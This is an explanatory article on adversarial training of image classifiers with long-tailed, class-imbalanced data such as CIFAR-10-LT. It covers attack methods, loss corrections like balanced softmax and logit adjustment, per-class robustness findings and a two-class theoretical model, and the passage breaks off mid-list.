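# Adversarial training on long-tailed and class-imbalanced datasets

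## Adversarial training and long-tailed data

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, to answer correctly even when someone has slightly altered the input to cause a mistake. At every training step, an attack algorithm computes new altered versions of the training images against the current model, and the model learns from them. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, call adversarial training one of the most effective defences known, but point out that almost all studies of it used datasets with equal numbers of images in every class.

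Real-world datasets are seldom balanced. A few classes supply most of the images and many supply only a handful each, so a plot of class sizes from largest to smallest has a long tail. The 2018 edition of iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, has 437,513 training images of 8,142 species, and its most common species has 500 times as many images as its rarest. Adversarial training on such data can leave the rare classes with almost no protection against attacks. Understanding why, and what might help, requires some mathematics from adversarial robustness and long-tailed recognition, two fields that developed separately.

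### Adversarial examples

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. Let $x$ be an image that the classifier $g$ assigns correctly to class $c$. By the definition of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, a valid image $z$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) \le \epsilon .$$

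Here $d$ is a distance between images, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. In most work on long-tailed data, $d$ is the largest change to any single pixel value and $\epsilon$ is 8/255. Each colour value can then change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, which people hardly notice.

The usual tool for finding such an image is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as a model with parameters $\theta$ does worse on image $x$ with true label $y$. The standard loss is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. From a starting point inside the budget, often a random one, PGD repeats

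$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. PGD moves each value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps every value within $\epsilon$ of the original. The "descent" in PGD's name is on the negative of the loss. PGD-20 takes 20 steps, while an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one.

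### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current parameters, keeps the labels, and makes a gradient update on the attacked images. The next batch needs new attacks because the update has changed the model.

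PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset, and found that the peaks it reached had very similar loss values. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. Against the strongest attacks they ran, their best networks were 89% accurate on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

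The inner and outer steps of adversarial training can use different losses. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) denote the inner loss, used to compute the attack, by $\mathcal{L}_A$ and the outer loss, used to update the model, by $\mathcal{L}_T$. Standard adversarial training uses cross-entropy for both. Separating them is useful with imbalanced data because a correction in favour of rare classes can go into either loss or both.

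TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty to the classification loss. Yue and colleagues write this penalty as $\beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(h(x'), h(x))$, where $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ are the model's outputs for the clean and attacked images, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty does not depend on the true label, so it is large whenever the attack shifts the prediction, whether or not the clean prediction was correct.

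### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack. An image that the model gets wrong anyway counts as wrong under attack too, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues relate the two through the boundary error:

$$A_{\text{robust}} = A_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{boundary}} .$$

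A model with 70% clean accuracy and 30% robust accuracy has a boundary error of 40 points, which means that for 40% of images its answer is correct but an attack within the budget can make it wrong. Robust accuracy can therefore rise because the model classifies more clean images correctly, or because the attack can change fewer of its correct answers. If clean accuracy rises by ten points and robust accuracy by one, the boundary error grows by nine.

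All this depends on the attack. A failed attack proves only that this attack failed, so a weak one makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein trace PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its predicted probability. When the model is nearly certain of the true class, $p_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and the whole expression vanishes. Multiplying every logit by a large constant changes no prediction, yet it can produce exactly this condition. In one published CIFAR-10 defence Croce and Hein found the gradient to be zero for almost every pixel value. They divided the logits by a constant, and PGD began to work.

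Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a ratio of logit differences, which does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model for its outputs. AutoAttack counts an image as robust if none of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, by more than ten points for 13 models. The results also count against the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues, at least in its strong form. On the models built for this type of perturbation, the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, while the self-adjusting version on the ratio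 loss, which also uses only gradients, left 48.53%. AutoAttack has since become the common test of robustness, and the public leaderboard RobustBench lists robust accuracy under it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the leaderboard as covering more than 120 defences.

### Building a long-tailed dataset

To control the degree of imbalance, researchers usually take a balanced dataset and delete images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 training images each, and 10,000 test images in all. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, trim the training classes by an exponential rule: class $i$, counting from 0, keeps $5000\,\mu^i$ images, with $\mu$ between 0 and 1. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. For a ratio of 50, $\mu^9$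 must equal 1/50, which makes $\mu$ about 0.647. In the dataset's usual class order, the result is this version of CIFAR-10-LT:

| Class | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 5,000 | 35.7% |
| Car | 3,237 | 23.1% |
| Bird | 2,096 | 15.0% |
| Cat | 1,357 | 9.7% |
| Deer | 879 | 6.3% |
| Dog | 569 | 4.1% |
| Frog | 368 | 2.6% |
| Horse | 238 | 1.7% |
| Ship | 154 | 1.1% |
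| Truck | 100 | 0.7% |

About 14,000 of the 50,000 images remain. The large classes are called head classes and the small ones tail classes, though papers use different cutoffs. CIFAR-100-LT follows the same rule with 100 classes of at most 500 images, so at a ratio of 50 the rarest class has ten images. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues also made imbalanced versions of Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images.

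The test set stays as it was, with 1,000 images per class. A test set in the training proportions would hide the failure under study: a classifier that was perfect on aeroplanes, cars and birds and never predicted anything else would score 74% on it. On the balanced test set the same classifier scores 30%. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, call the corresponding quantity the balanced error, the plain average of the error rates of the separate classes:

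$$\mathrm{BER}(f) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y=1}^{K} P\big(\text{prediction} \neq y \mid \text{true class is } y\big).$$

Keeping the test set balanced also has a practical benefit. If it were reduced in the same proportions as the training set, it would contain only 20 trucks, and classifying one more or one fewer of them correctly would change that class's accuracy by five percentage points.

### Balanced softmax

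Training and test data now differ in a known way: the class frequencies have changed and, in principle, nothing else has. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, derive a correction for this from Bayes' rule. Let $n_j$ be the number of training images in class $j$, $n$ the total, and $K$ the number of classes. Write $p$ for probabilities on the balanced test set and $\hat p$ for those on the training set. Suppose that images of a given class come from the same distribution $p(x\mid j)$ in both. Then

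$$p(j\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid j)}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \hat p(j\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid j)}{\hat p(x)}\cdot\frac{n_j}{n}.$$

Dividing the second by the first leaves $n_j$ times a factor that is the same for every class, so $\hat p(j\mid x)$ is proportional to $n_j\,p(j\mid x)$. The scores $\eta_j$ should describe the test set, which means that the softmax function, the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, should give $p(j\mid x) = e^{\eta_j}/\sum_i e^{\eta_i}$. It follows that

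$$\hat p(j\mid x) = \frac{n_j e^{\eta_j}}{\sum_i n_i e^{\eta_i}} = \frac{e^{\eta_j + \log n_j}}{\sum_i e^{\eta_i + \log n_i}} .$$

Balanced softmax is cross-entropy with this expression as the predicted probability. It takes one line of code, which adds $\log n_j$ to each score before computing the training loss. The scores are left unchanged at test time.

If a model gives truck and aeroplane equal scores for a training photograph of a truck, ordinary cross-entropy treats the two classes as equally likely. With 5,000 aeroplane images and 100 truck images in the training set, balanced softmax raises the aeroplane score by $\log(5000/100) = 3.91$ relative to the truck score. This makes aeroplane 50 times as likely as truck and increases the loss. To reach the same loss as under cross-entropy, training must raise the truck score about 3.91 further relative to the aeroplane score. The model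 keeps this larger margin at test time, when the adjustment is no longer applied.

On clean images, the correction helps most when the imbalance is large. With a ResNet-32, a small image network, Ren and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT from 71.2% to 79.0% at an imbalance ratio of 200, from 77.4% to 83.1% at 100, and from 90.0% to 90.9% at 10. They also derived a similar formula from a theoretical bound on test error, but with $n_j^{1/4}$ in place of the $n_j$ given by Bayes' rule. This weaker correction reached only 71.6% at a ratio of 200, which favours the Bayesian derivation.

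### Logit adjustment

The correction can also wait until training is over. A model trained with plain cross-entropy on long-tailed data estimates $\hat p(j \mid x)$, and dividing by the class frequency $\pi_j = n_j/n$ recovers the balanced probability up to a common factor. In terms of the logits $f_j(x)$, Menon and colleagues predict

$$\arg\max_j \; \big[f_j(x) - \tau \log \pi_j\big],$$

with $\tau = 1$ as the value that theory gives and other values to compensate for a network's over- or underconfidence. They call this post-hoc logit adjustment. They also define a logit-adjusted loss, which adds $\tau\log\pi_j$ during training; at $\tau = 1$ it is the same as balanced softmax, because $\log \pi_j$ and $\log n_j$ differ by a constant that cancels.

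The two forms are closely related. If $f$ minimises the adjusted loss, then $g_j = f_j + \tau\log\pi_j$ minimises ordinary cross-entropy, and predicting from $f$ is the same as subtracting $\tau\log\pi_j$ from $g_j$ before predicting. For convex problems, both routes should therefore lead to the same classifier, but neural network training is not convex, so they can lead to different ones. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, Menon and colleagues measured a balanced error of 27.16% for plain training, 22.60% for subtraction after training and 22.33% for the adjusted loss. Subtraction with the best possible $\tau$ reached 19.08%, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because the best $\tau$ is not known in advance. Using both forms together is a mistake because it corrects for the same shift twice.

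All of this assumes that $p(x\mid j)$ is the same in training and test. CIFAR-10-LT satisfies this by construction, since its training and test images of each class come from the same distribution. But a hundred truck images are a small sample of that distribution, and *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that a model trained on so few images generalises poorly to the variety in the test set. Adjusting for class frequencies alone cannot correct this poor generalisation.

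### Reweighting, resampling and the effective number

Older remedies change how much each image counts. Reweighting multiplies the loss of an image from class $j$ by a factor such as $1/n_j$. Resampling draws images from rare classes more often, or from common classes less often. With equal draws per class in the dataset above, a pass of 14,000 draws uses each truck picture about 14 times and leaves out most of the aeroplanes. Cao and colleagues note that repeating the few rare images leads the network to memorise them, discarding common ones wastes data, and very large weights make training unstable. Menon and colleagues raise a deeper objection to reweighting. If a network can fit its training set perfectly, the same solution gives zero loss under any weights, so the weights may barely affect the boundary between classes.

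Cui and colleagues kept reweighting but questioned the factor $1/n_j$. Their premise is that images overlap in content, so that the five-thousandth aeroplane adds less than the fiftieth. Suppose that a class contains $N$ distinct prototypes, and that each new image either repeats something already covered or adds one unit. If the images so far cover an expected $E_{n-1}$ units, the next one is a repeat with probability $E_{n-1}/N$, which gives

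$$E_n = 1 + \frac{N-1}{N}E_{n-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

$E_n$ is the effective number of samples, and the class-balanced loss weights each class by $1/E_{n_j}$. Since nobody knows $N$, $\beta$ becomes a setting to tune, and it matters a great deal. For the largest and smallest classes of the example it gives:

| $\beta$ | Effective number, aeroplane | Effective number, truck | Weight of a truck image relative to an aeroplane image |
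|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63 | 1.6 |
| 0.999 | 993 | 95 | 10.4 |
| 0.9999 | 3,935 | 99.5 | 39.5 |
| approaching 1 | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |

On CIFAR-10-LT the best value was 0.9999, which weights classes almost by inverse frequency. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 200, the same value raised the error of softmax cross-entropy from 65.16% to 74.53%. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the narrower classes of CIFAR-100, which should contain fewer distinct prototypes. The formula allows any degree of reweighting from none to full, but the best value must still be found by trial.

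Combining resampling with a loss that already adjusts for class frequency can overcorrect for imbalance. Ren and colleagues show that balanced softmax with class-balanced sampling can weight a class by roughly $1/n_j^2$, where $n_j$ is its number of training examples, so a 50-fold difference in class size becomes a 2,500-fold difference in weight. When they retrained only the final layer at an imbalance ratio of 200, adding the sampling cut accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 45.1% to 42.0% but raised it on CIFAR-10-LT from 78.6% to 80.6%. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports that adding resampling to logit adjustment on CIFAR-100-LT, at a ratio of 100, raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common from 62.4% to 48.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

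### Class frequency and class difficulty

Every correction above uses only the number of training images in each class, but some classes are harder than others for reasons unrelated to their size. Cui and colleagues note that rare classes tend to have higher losses, but that there is no direct connection between the difficulty of an image and the size of its class. Yue and colleagues cite several studies in which adversarial training produced large differences in robustness between classes even though the data was balanced. In 2024 they still considered it an open question whether a long tail makes those differences worse.

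The standard datasets make the two effects hard to tell apart. The exponential rule assigns sizes by position in the class list, so in the usual version of CIFAR-10-LT, trucks are always the rarest class and aeroplanes the most common. Low robust accuracy on trucks could come from having 100 images or from something about trucks, and only a comparison with truck accuracy in a model trained on balanced data can separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues also observe that trimming a class both makes it rare relative to the others and leaves it with few images in absolute terms. Balanced softmax and logit adjustment address only relative rarity. They can even disadvantage a class that is common but easy to attack, because they lower its score relative to other classes based on its size, regardless of how often attacks on it succeed.

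## How class imbalance takes robustness from rare classes

In 2021, Wu and colleagues trained networks on balanced and long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, and compared their accuracy on each class. With ordinary training on the long-tailed version, clean accuracy fell from the head classes to the tail classes, as is common in long-tailed recognition. With adversarial training, robust accuracy fell in the same order.

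Adversarial training also widened the gap in clean accuracy between common and rare classes. It usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, even on balanced data. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, it lowered the clean accuracy of WideResNet-34-10, a large image network, from 77.2% to 62.3%, and rare classes lost the most. This leaves fewer correct predictions on rare classes that could remain correct under attack.

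### Imbalance and shortage of data

CIFAR-10-LT has far fewer images than CIFAR-10, so lower accuracy could simply result from having less data. To check this, Wu and colleagues built a third training set with as many images as the long-tailed one but the same number in every class. At an imbalance ratio of 50, this set has about 1,400 images per class.

Adversarial training on this small balanced set gave lower accuracy in every class than training on the full dataset, so the shortage of data hurt all classes. With the long-tailed set, accuracy on both clean and attacked images declined from head to tail, and the head classes were more robust than under balanced training. The imbalance therefore favoured the head classes at the expense of the tail classes.

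The gain in the head classes is the clearest evidence that imbalance has an effect of its own. Aeroplanes have 5,000 images in both the full and the long-tailed dataset, so any extra robustness on aeroplanes cannot come from extra pictures of them. Every other class is smaller in the long-tailed dataset. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to prediction bias. A network that has seen mostly aeroplanes and cars tends to predict those classes, which makes it harder for an attacker to get an aeroplane misread as a truck and easier to get a truck misread as an aeroplane.

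Part of the bias is visible in the network's final layer, which scores each class by multiplying the image's features by that class's weight vector. These vectors tended to be shorter for rarer classes. A rare class then gets a lower score than a common one even when the image's features align equally well with both vectors.

The long-tailed set has fewer trucks than the small balanced set, both in absolute terms and relative to other classes, so the control does not separate the effects of these two differences. A balanced set with 100 images per class would help to separate them, but the comparison did not include one.

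### Near-zero robustness behind an ordinary average

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, measured how badly imbalance can affect the rarest class. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller image network, on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50 with four methods that make no allowance for imbalance: standard adversarial training (AT); TRADES; MART, which weights each training image by the model's confidence on it; and AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its input images. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the checkpoint with the highest overall accuracy under PGD-20.

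| Method | Clean, all classes | PGD-20, all classes | AutoAttack, all classes | Clean, trucks | PGD-20, trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 52.71 | 29.30 | 27.57 | 12.7 | 1.0 |
| TRADES | 45.79 | 28.66 | 27.01 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| MART | 44.03 | 29.36 | 27.59 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| AWP | 51.69 | 32.42 | 30.35 | 5.3 | 0.2 |

Under PGD-20, the network trained with standard adversarial training correctly classified ten of the 1,000 test images of trucks, and the one trained with AWP classified two. AWP has the highest overall robust accuracy in the table but the lowest on trucks.

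The network is less robust on trucks both because it recognises few of them and because those it does recognise are easier to attack. With standard adversarial training, it recognises only 127 of the 1,000 trucks when there is no attack. The attack then overturns 117 of those 127 correct answers, or 92%, compared with 44% of correct answers over all classes.

The average barely reflects this, because trucks are only one of ten classes. With standard adversarial training, the other nine classes average 32.4% accuracy under PGD-20. Bringing trucks up to that level would raise the overall average by only about three points, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary difference between two methods.

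Choosing a checkpoint by its overall robust accuracy can also mean lower accuracy on the rare class. When standard adversarial training ran to its last epoch (pass through the training data), overall accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 29.3% to 27.0%. But on trucks, the rare class, clean accuracy rose from 12.7% to 20.8% and robust accuracy from 1.0% to 2.2%. Accuracy on trucks rose similarly with MART and AWP, but not with TRADES.

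A larger network did not help much. With WideResNet-34-10, robust accuracy on trucks was 2.1% for standard adversarial training, 0.3% for TRADES and 0.9% for MART. Cho and colleagues give identical best-checkpoint figures for AWP on both networks, which suggests a copying error. The overall robust accuracy for AWP is still plausible. In separate runs with ResNet-18, Yue and colleagues measured 31.2% for AWP under PGD, and between 27.3% and 30.3% for the other three methods.

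The collapse is less extreme on the other standard datasets. For CIFAR-100-LT, Cho and colleagues used an imbalance ratio of 10 and averaged over the ten rarest classes. The four methods reached 17% to 22% robust accuracy under PGD-20 overall and 7% to 9% on those ten classes. On Tiny-ImageNet-LT, also at a ratio of 10, they reached 14% to 15% overall and 5% to 6% on the 20 rarest of 200 classes. Robust accuracy on the rare classes was still less than half the overall figure, but well above zero. The imbalance was milder, and an average over ten or twenty classes can be much higher than the accuracy on the worst class.

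How serious the problem looks therefore depends on which classes count as the tail. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the tail as the 80% of classes with the fewest training images. In CIFAR-10-LT, that is every class except aeroplanes and cars, so the tail average covers both birds, the third-largest class, and trucks, the smallest. A method could raise that average considerably without making trucks any more robust.

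### Rising imbalance

Wu and colleagues also trained WideResNet-34-10 at different imbalance ratios, using standard adversarial training and TRADES. Their AutoAttack figures come from two of its four attacks, because the other two found few further adversarial examples. All accuracies are percentages averaged over the ten classes.

| Imbalance ratio | Trucks in training set | AT, clean | AT, AutoAttack | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack |
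|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 79.45 | 35.51 | 72.92 | 37.33 |
| 20 | 250 | 74.09 | 32.02 | 65.17 | 33.06 |
| 50 | 100 | 62.33 | 28.15 | 54.29 | 28.94 |
| 100 | 50 | 56.72 | 25.97 | 45.67 | 25.93 |

When the imbalance ratio rose from 10 to 100, standard adversarial training lost 22.7 points of clean accuracy and 9.5 points under AutoAttack. TRADES lost more on both measures, and its lead under AutoAttack disappeared. Some of the decline comes from having less data, since the training set also shrank from about 20,400 images to about 12,400.

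The boundary error, the gap between clean and robust accuracy, also shrank, from 43.9 points to 30.8 for standard adversarial training. It shrank because the network gave fewer correct answers on clean inputs, while AutoAttack still overturned 54% to 57% of them at every ratio. On this evidence alone, imbalance seems to reduce the number of correct answers without making them easier to attack.

The truck figures contradict that reading. The average probably combines two effects that offset each other. As the ratio rises, the tail classes grow weaker, but more of the remaining correct answers come from head classes, which imbalance makes harder to attack.

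### A two-class model

Cho and colleagues explain why rare classes are less robust with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has a common class, $y=+1$, and a rare class, $y=-1$, with $r$ common examples for every rare one. Each example has $n$ independent, normally distributed features with variance 1. Their mean is $+\eta$ in the common class and $-\eta$ in the rare class, so a larger $\eta$ makes the classes easier to separate. An attacker may shift each feature by up to $\epsilon$, which is smaller than $\eta$.

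The classifier is linear. It predicts the common class when $\sum_k w_k x_k + b$ is positive and the rare class when it is negative. All features are equally informative, so the best classifier gives them equal weights, which can be set to $1/\sqrt n$. It then needs only one number per example, the score

$$s = \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{\sqrt n},$$

which has variance 1 and a mean of $+\sqrt n\,\eta$ or $-\sqrt n\,\eta$, depending on the class. The best attack shifts every feature by $\epsilon$ towards the other class and so moves the score by $\sqrt n\,\epsilon$. The only thing left to choose is the bias $b$. A positive $b$ favours the common class.

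Let $m$ be the distance from zero to the mean score of each class. It is $\sqrt n\,\eta$ for clean examples and $\sqrt n(\eta-\epsilon)$ for attacked ones. The overall error is

$$R(b) = \frac{r}{r+1}\,\Phi(-m-b) + \frac{1}{r+1}\,\Phi(-m+b),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The first term counts mistakes on the common class and the second counts mistakes on the rare class. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{2mb} = r$, and therefore

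$$b^* = \frac{\ln r}{2m}.$$

The smaller $m$ is, the larger the best bias. When the scores of the two classes overlap heavily, a score reveals little about which class produced it, and the best guess depends more on which class is more common. An attack brings the classes closer together. A classifier trained to minimise error under attack therefore has a larger bias towards the common class than one trained on clean examples:

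$$b_{\text{nat}} = \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n\,\eta}, \qquad b_{\text{rob}} = \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n\,(\eta-\epsilon)} .$$

The theorem of Cho and colleagues gives the error that each bias produces on the rare class. Under attack, the errors of the naturally trained and the adversarially trained classifier are

$$R_{\text{rare}}(\text{nat}) = \Phi\Big(-\sqrt n(\eta-\epsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n\,\eta}\Big),$$

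$$R_{\text{rare}}(\text{rob}) = \Phi\Big(-\sqrt n(\eta-\epsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt n\,(\eta-\epsilon)}\Big).$$

Both errors grow with $r$, and the second is larger whenever $r > 1$. In this model, adversarial training on imbalanced data leaves the rare class less robust than ordinary training does.

### A worked example

With two features, $\eta = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and five common examples for every rare one, the bias is 0.57 for the naturally trained classifier and 1.14 for the adversarially trained one. The table gives the error rates of both classifiers and of one with no bias. The last two columns give the error under attack, averaged over the two classes, first weighted 5 to 1 as in the training data and then weighted equally.

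| Classifier | Rare class, clean | Rare class, attacked | Common class, clean | Common class, attacked | Attacked, 5:1 mix | Attacked, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained, $b=0.57$ | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained, $b=1.14$ | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| No bias, $b=0$ | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The adversarially trained classifier assigns an example to the rare class only if its score is below $-1.14$. Clean rare examples have an average score of $-1.41$, so it classifies most of them correctly. The attack raises that average to $-0.71$, above the threshold, and the classifier misclassifies two thirds of the attacked examples.

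Adversarial training still succeeds by its own objective, which weights the classes by their training proportions. Under this weighting, the error under attack falls from 0.16 to 0.14, because a small gain on the common class counts five times as much as an equal change on the rare one. With equal weights, as on a balanced test set, the error rises from 0.27 to 0.35.

The example also reproduces two of Wu and colleagues' observations on CIFAR-10. First, adversarial training nearly doubles the clean error on the rare class, from 0.20 to 0.39, without increasing it on the common class. Second, the common class becomes more robust than it would be with balanced data. With $r=1$, both classes have an error of 0.24 under attack, but with $r=5$, the common class has an error of 0.03.

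Removing the bias brings the error on both classes back to 0.24. This correction is the simplest form of logit adjustment. A logistic classifier trained on attacked examples learns a difference of $2ms + \ln r$ between the two classes' scores, and subtracting $\ln r$ leaves a rule that depends only on the sign of $s$. The remaining error comes from the overlap between the attacked classes, which no choice of bias can remove.

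The error on attacked rare examples grows quickly with the ratio $r$. At $r=2$, it is 0.32 for the naturally trained classifier and 0.41 for the adversarially trained one. At $r=50$, the errors are 0.75 and 0.98. At this ratio the adversarially trained classifier almost always predicts the common class, but its overall robust accuracy is still 98% when the classes appear in their training proportions. Its 2% robust accuracy on the rare class happens to be close to the truck results, but this doesn't validate the model, since other values of $n$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ would give different figures.

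### From the model to real networks

To check the theorem, Cho and colleagues first fitted logistic regressions to data sampled from the model, at ratios of 1, 2 and 5, and found the predicted pattern. They then trained deep networks on CIFAR-10-LT at several ratios and attacked them with PGD. The adversarially trained networks were more robust over all classes, but the naturally trained ones did better on the tail class, as the theorem predicts.

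That second experiment used a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. Its result cannot carry over to 8/255, where ordinary training gives no robustness. Wu and colleagues tested a naturally trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT, and its robust accuracy was 0.00% under both PGD and AutoAttack on both datasets. Robust accuracy was therefore zero for every class, so even the ten trucks classified correctly under attack after standard adversarial training are an improvement.

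The result at 2/255 also has a simpler explanation. Naturally trained networks have higher clean accuracy on tail classes than adversarially trained ones, and robust accuracy approaches clean accuracy as the perturbation budget approaches zero. An attack at 2/255 may be too weak to erase that advantage. The experiment shows that adversarial training can lower a rare class's accuracy under small perturbations, but it is weak evidence that the larger bias in the theorem is the cause.

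The model fails at 8/255 because it omits the main benefit of adversarial training. With $r=1$, both biases are zero and the two classifiers are identical, so adversarial training on balanced data has no effect in the model. Every feature's mean, $\eta$, is larger than $\epsilon$, so an attack can weaken the average evidence from a feature but cannot reverse it. Real networks also rely on patterns that tiny image changes can reverse, and adversarial training makes them rely on such patterns less. In tests by Wu and colleagues on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, this raised overall robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 28 points.

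The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing classes within one adversarially trained network than for comparing adversarial with ordinary training. It shows how optimising average robustness moves the decision boundary into the rare class's region, and why the boundary moves further when attacks bring the classes closer together. This part of the argument is supported by the finding that head classes became more robust under imbalance, which came from comparing adversarially trained networks with each other.

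### Too few examples

The model also doesn't account for a shortage of data. Its classifiers are optimal for exactly known distributions, and class size matters only through the ratio $r$. The model gives the same result for 100 trucks and 5,000 aeroplanes as for 100,000 trucks and five million aeroplanes. A real network trained on the smaller dataset has to learn from 100 images what trucks look like and which of their features survive an attack.

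Subtracting $\ln r$ makes the two classes equally robust in the model, but it may not do so in a network that has learned too little about trucks. Cho and colleagues supplemented a frequency correction with guidance from a second network trained on a rebalanced dataset.

### Classes that are hard at any size

The two classes in the model are mirror images apart from their frequency, whereas real classes also differ in difficulty. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the quantity of data. On balanced CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that classes differed little in clean accuracy but greatly in robust accuracy, with birds, cats and deer clearly the weakest. They plotted the network's internal features in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar images close together. The cats formed a loose cluster that partly overlapped with others, and all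 three classes spread out further under attack.

When a training method corrects for class frequency, the least robust class can be one that is hard to classify rather than one that is rare. Yue and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of each class under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT. In discussing their own method, which makes such a correction, they report that cats remained the least robust class, although several other classes have far fewer training images. They suggest that the cause lies in the class itself. This finding probably does not extend to standard adversarial training, where robust accuracy on trucks, the rarest class, is already close to zero.

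Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on cats was higher with the long-tailed training set than with the full one, even though the long-tailed set keeps only 27% of the cat pictures. They attribute this to prediction bias, since cats outnumber all six classes that follow them in the list, including dogs. Trucks, by contrast, probably most resemble cars, which are the second largest class. There are 32 images of cars for every image of a truck. If the two-class model applies to each pair of similar classes, a class's robustness depends less on its rank in the whole dataset than on how much the classes most similar to it outnumber it.

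## Long-tailed recognition methods inside adversarial training, 2021

Researchers developed balanced softmax, reweighting and similar methods for clean images. In 2021, Wu and colleagues tested whether these methods also help under attack by combining 15 variants with adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50. Many variants recovered much of the lost clean accuracy, but none improved robust accuracy much, and some of the apparent gains came from a weakness in the test.

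### Where a correction can enter

Researchers can add a correction for class frequency to adversarial training at five points: in image sampling, in the inner loss that guides the attack, in the outer loss that updates the network, in a short round of fine-tuning afterwards, and at prediction time.

Resampling changes the draw, picking images of class $i$ with a frequency proportional to $1/n_i$. For corrections to the loss, Wu and colleagues use one general formula:

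$$\mathcal{L}' = -r(y)\,\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}, \qquad z_i = g_i(W_i, f(x)).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features that the network extracts from an image, and $W_i$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $i$. In plain adversarial training, $r(y)=1$ and $z_i = W_i^T f(x)$. Reweighting makes $r(y)$ larger for rare classes, while other methods change the scores:

- Class-aware bias adds $\log n_i$ to each score, which is balanced softmax.
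- Class-aware margin subtracts an amount proportional to $n_y^{-1/4}$ from the true class's score, so the network must recognise a truck with more room to spare than an aeroplane.
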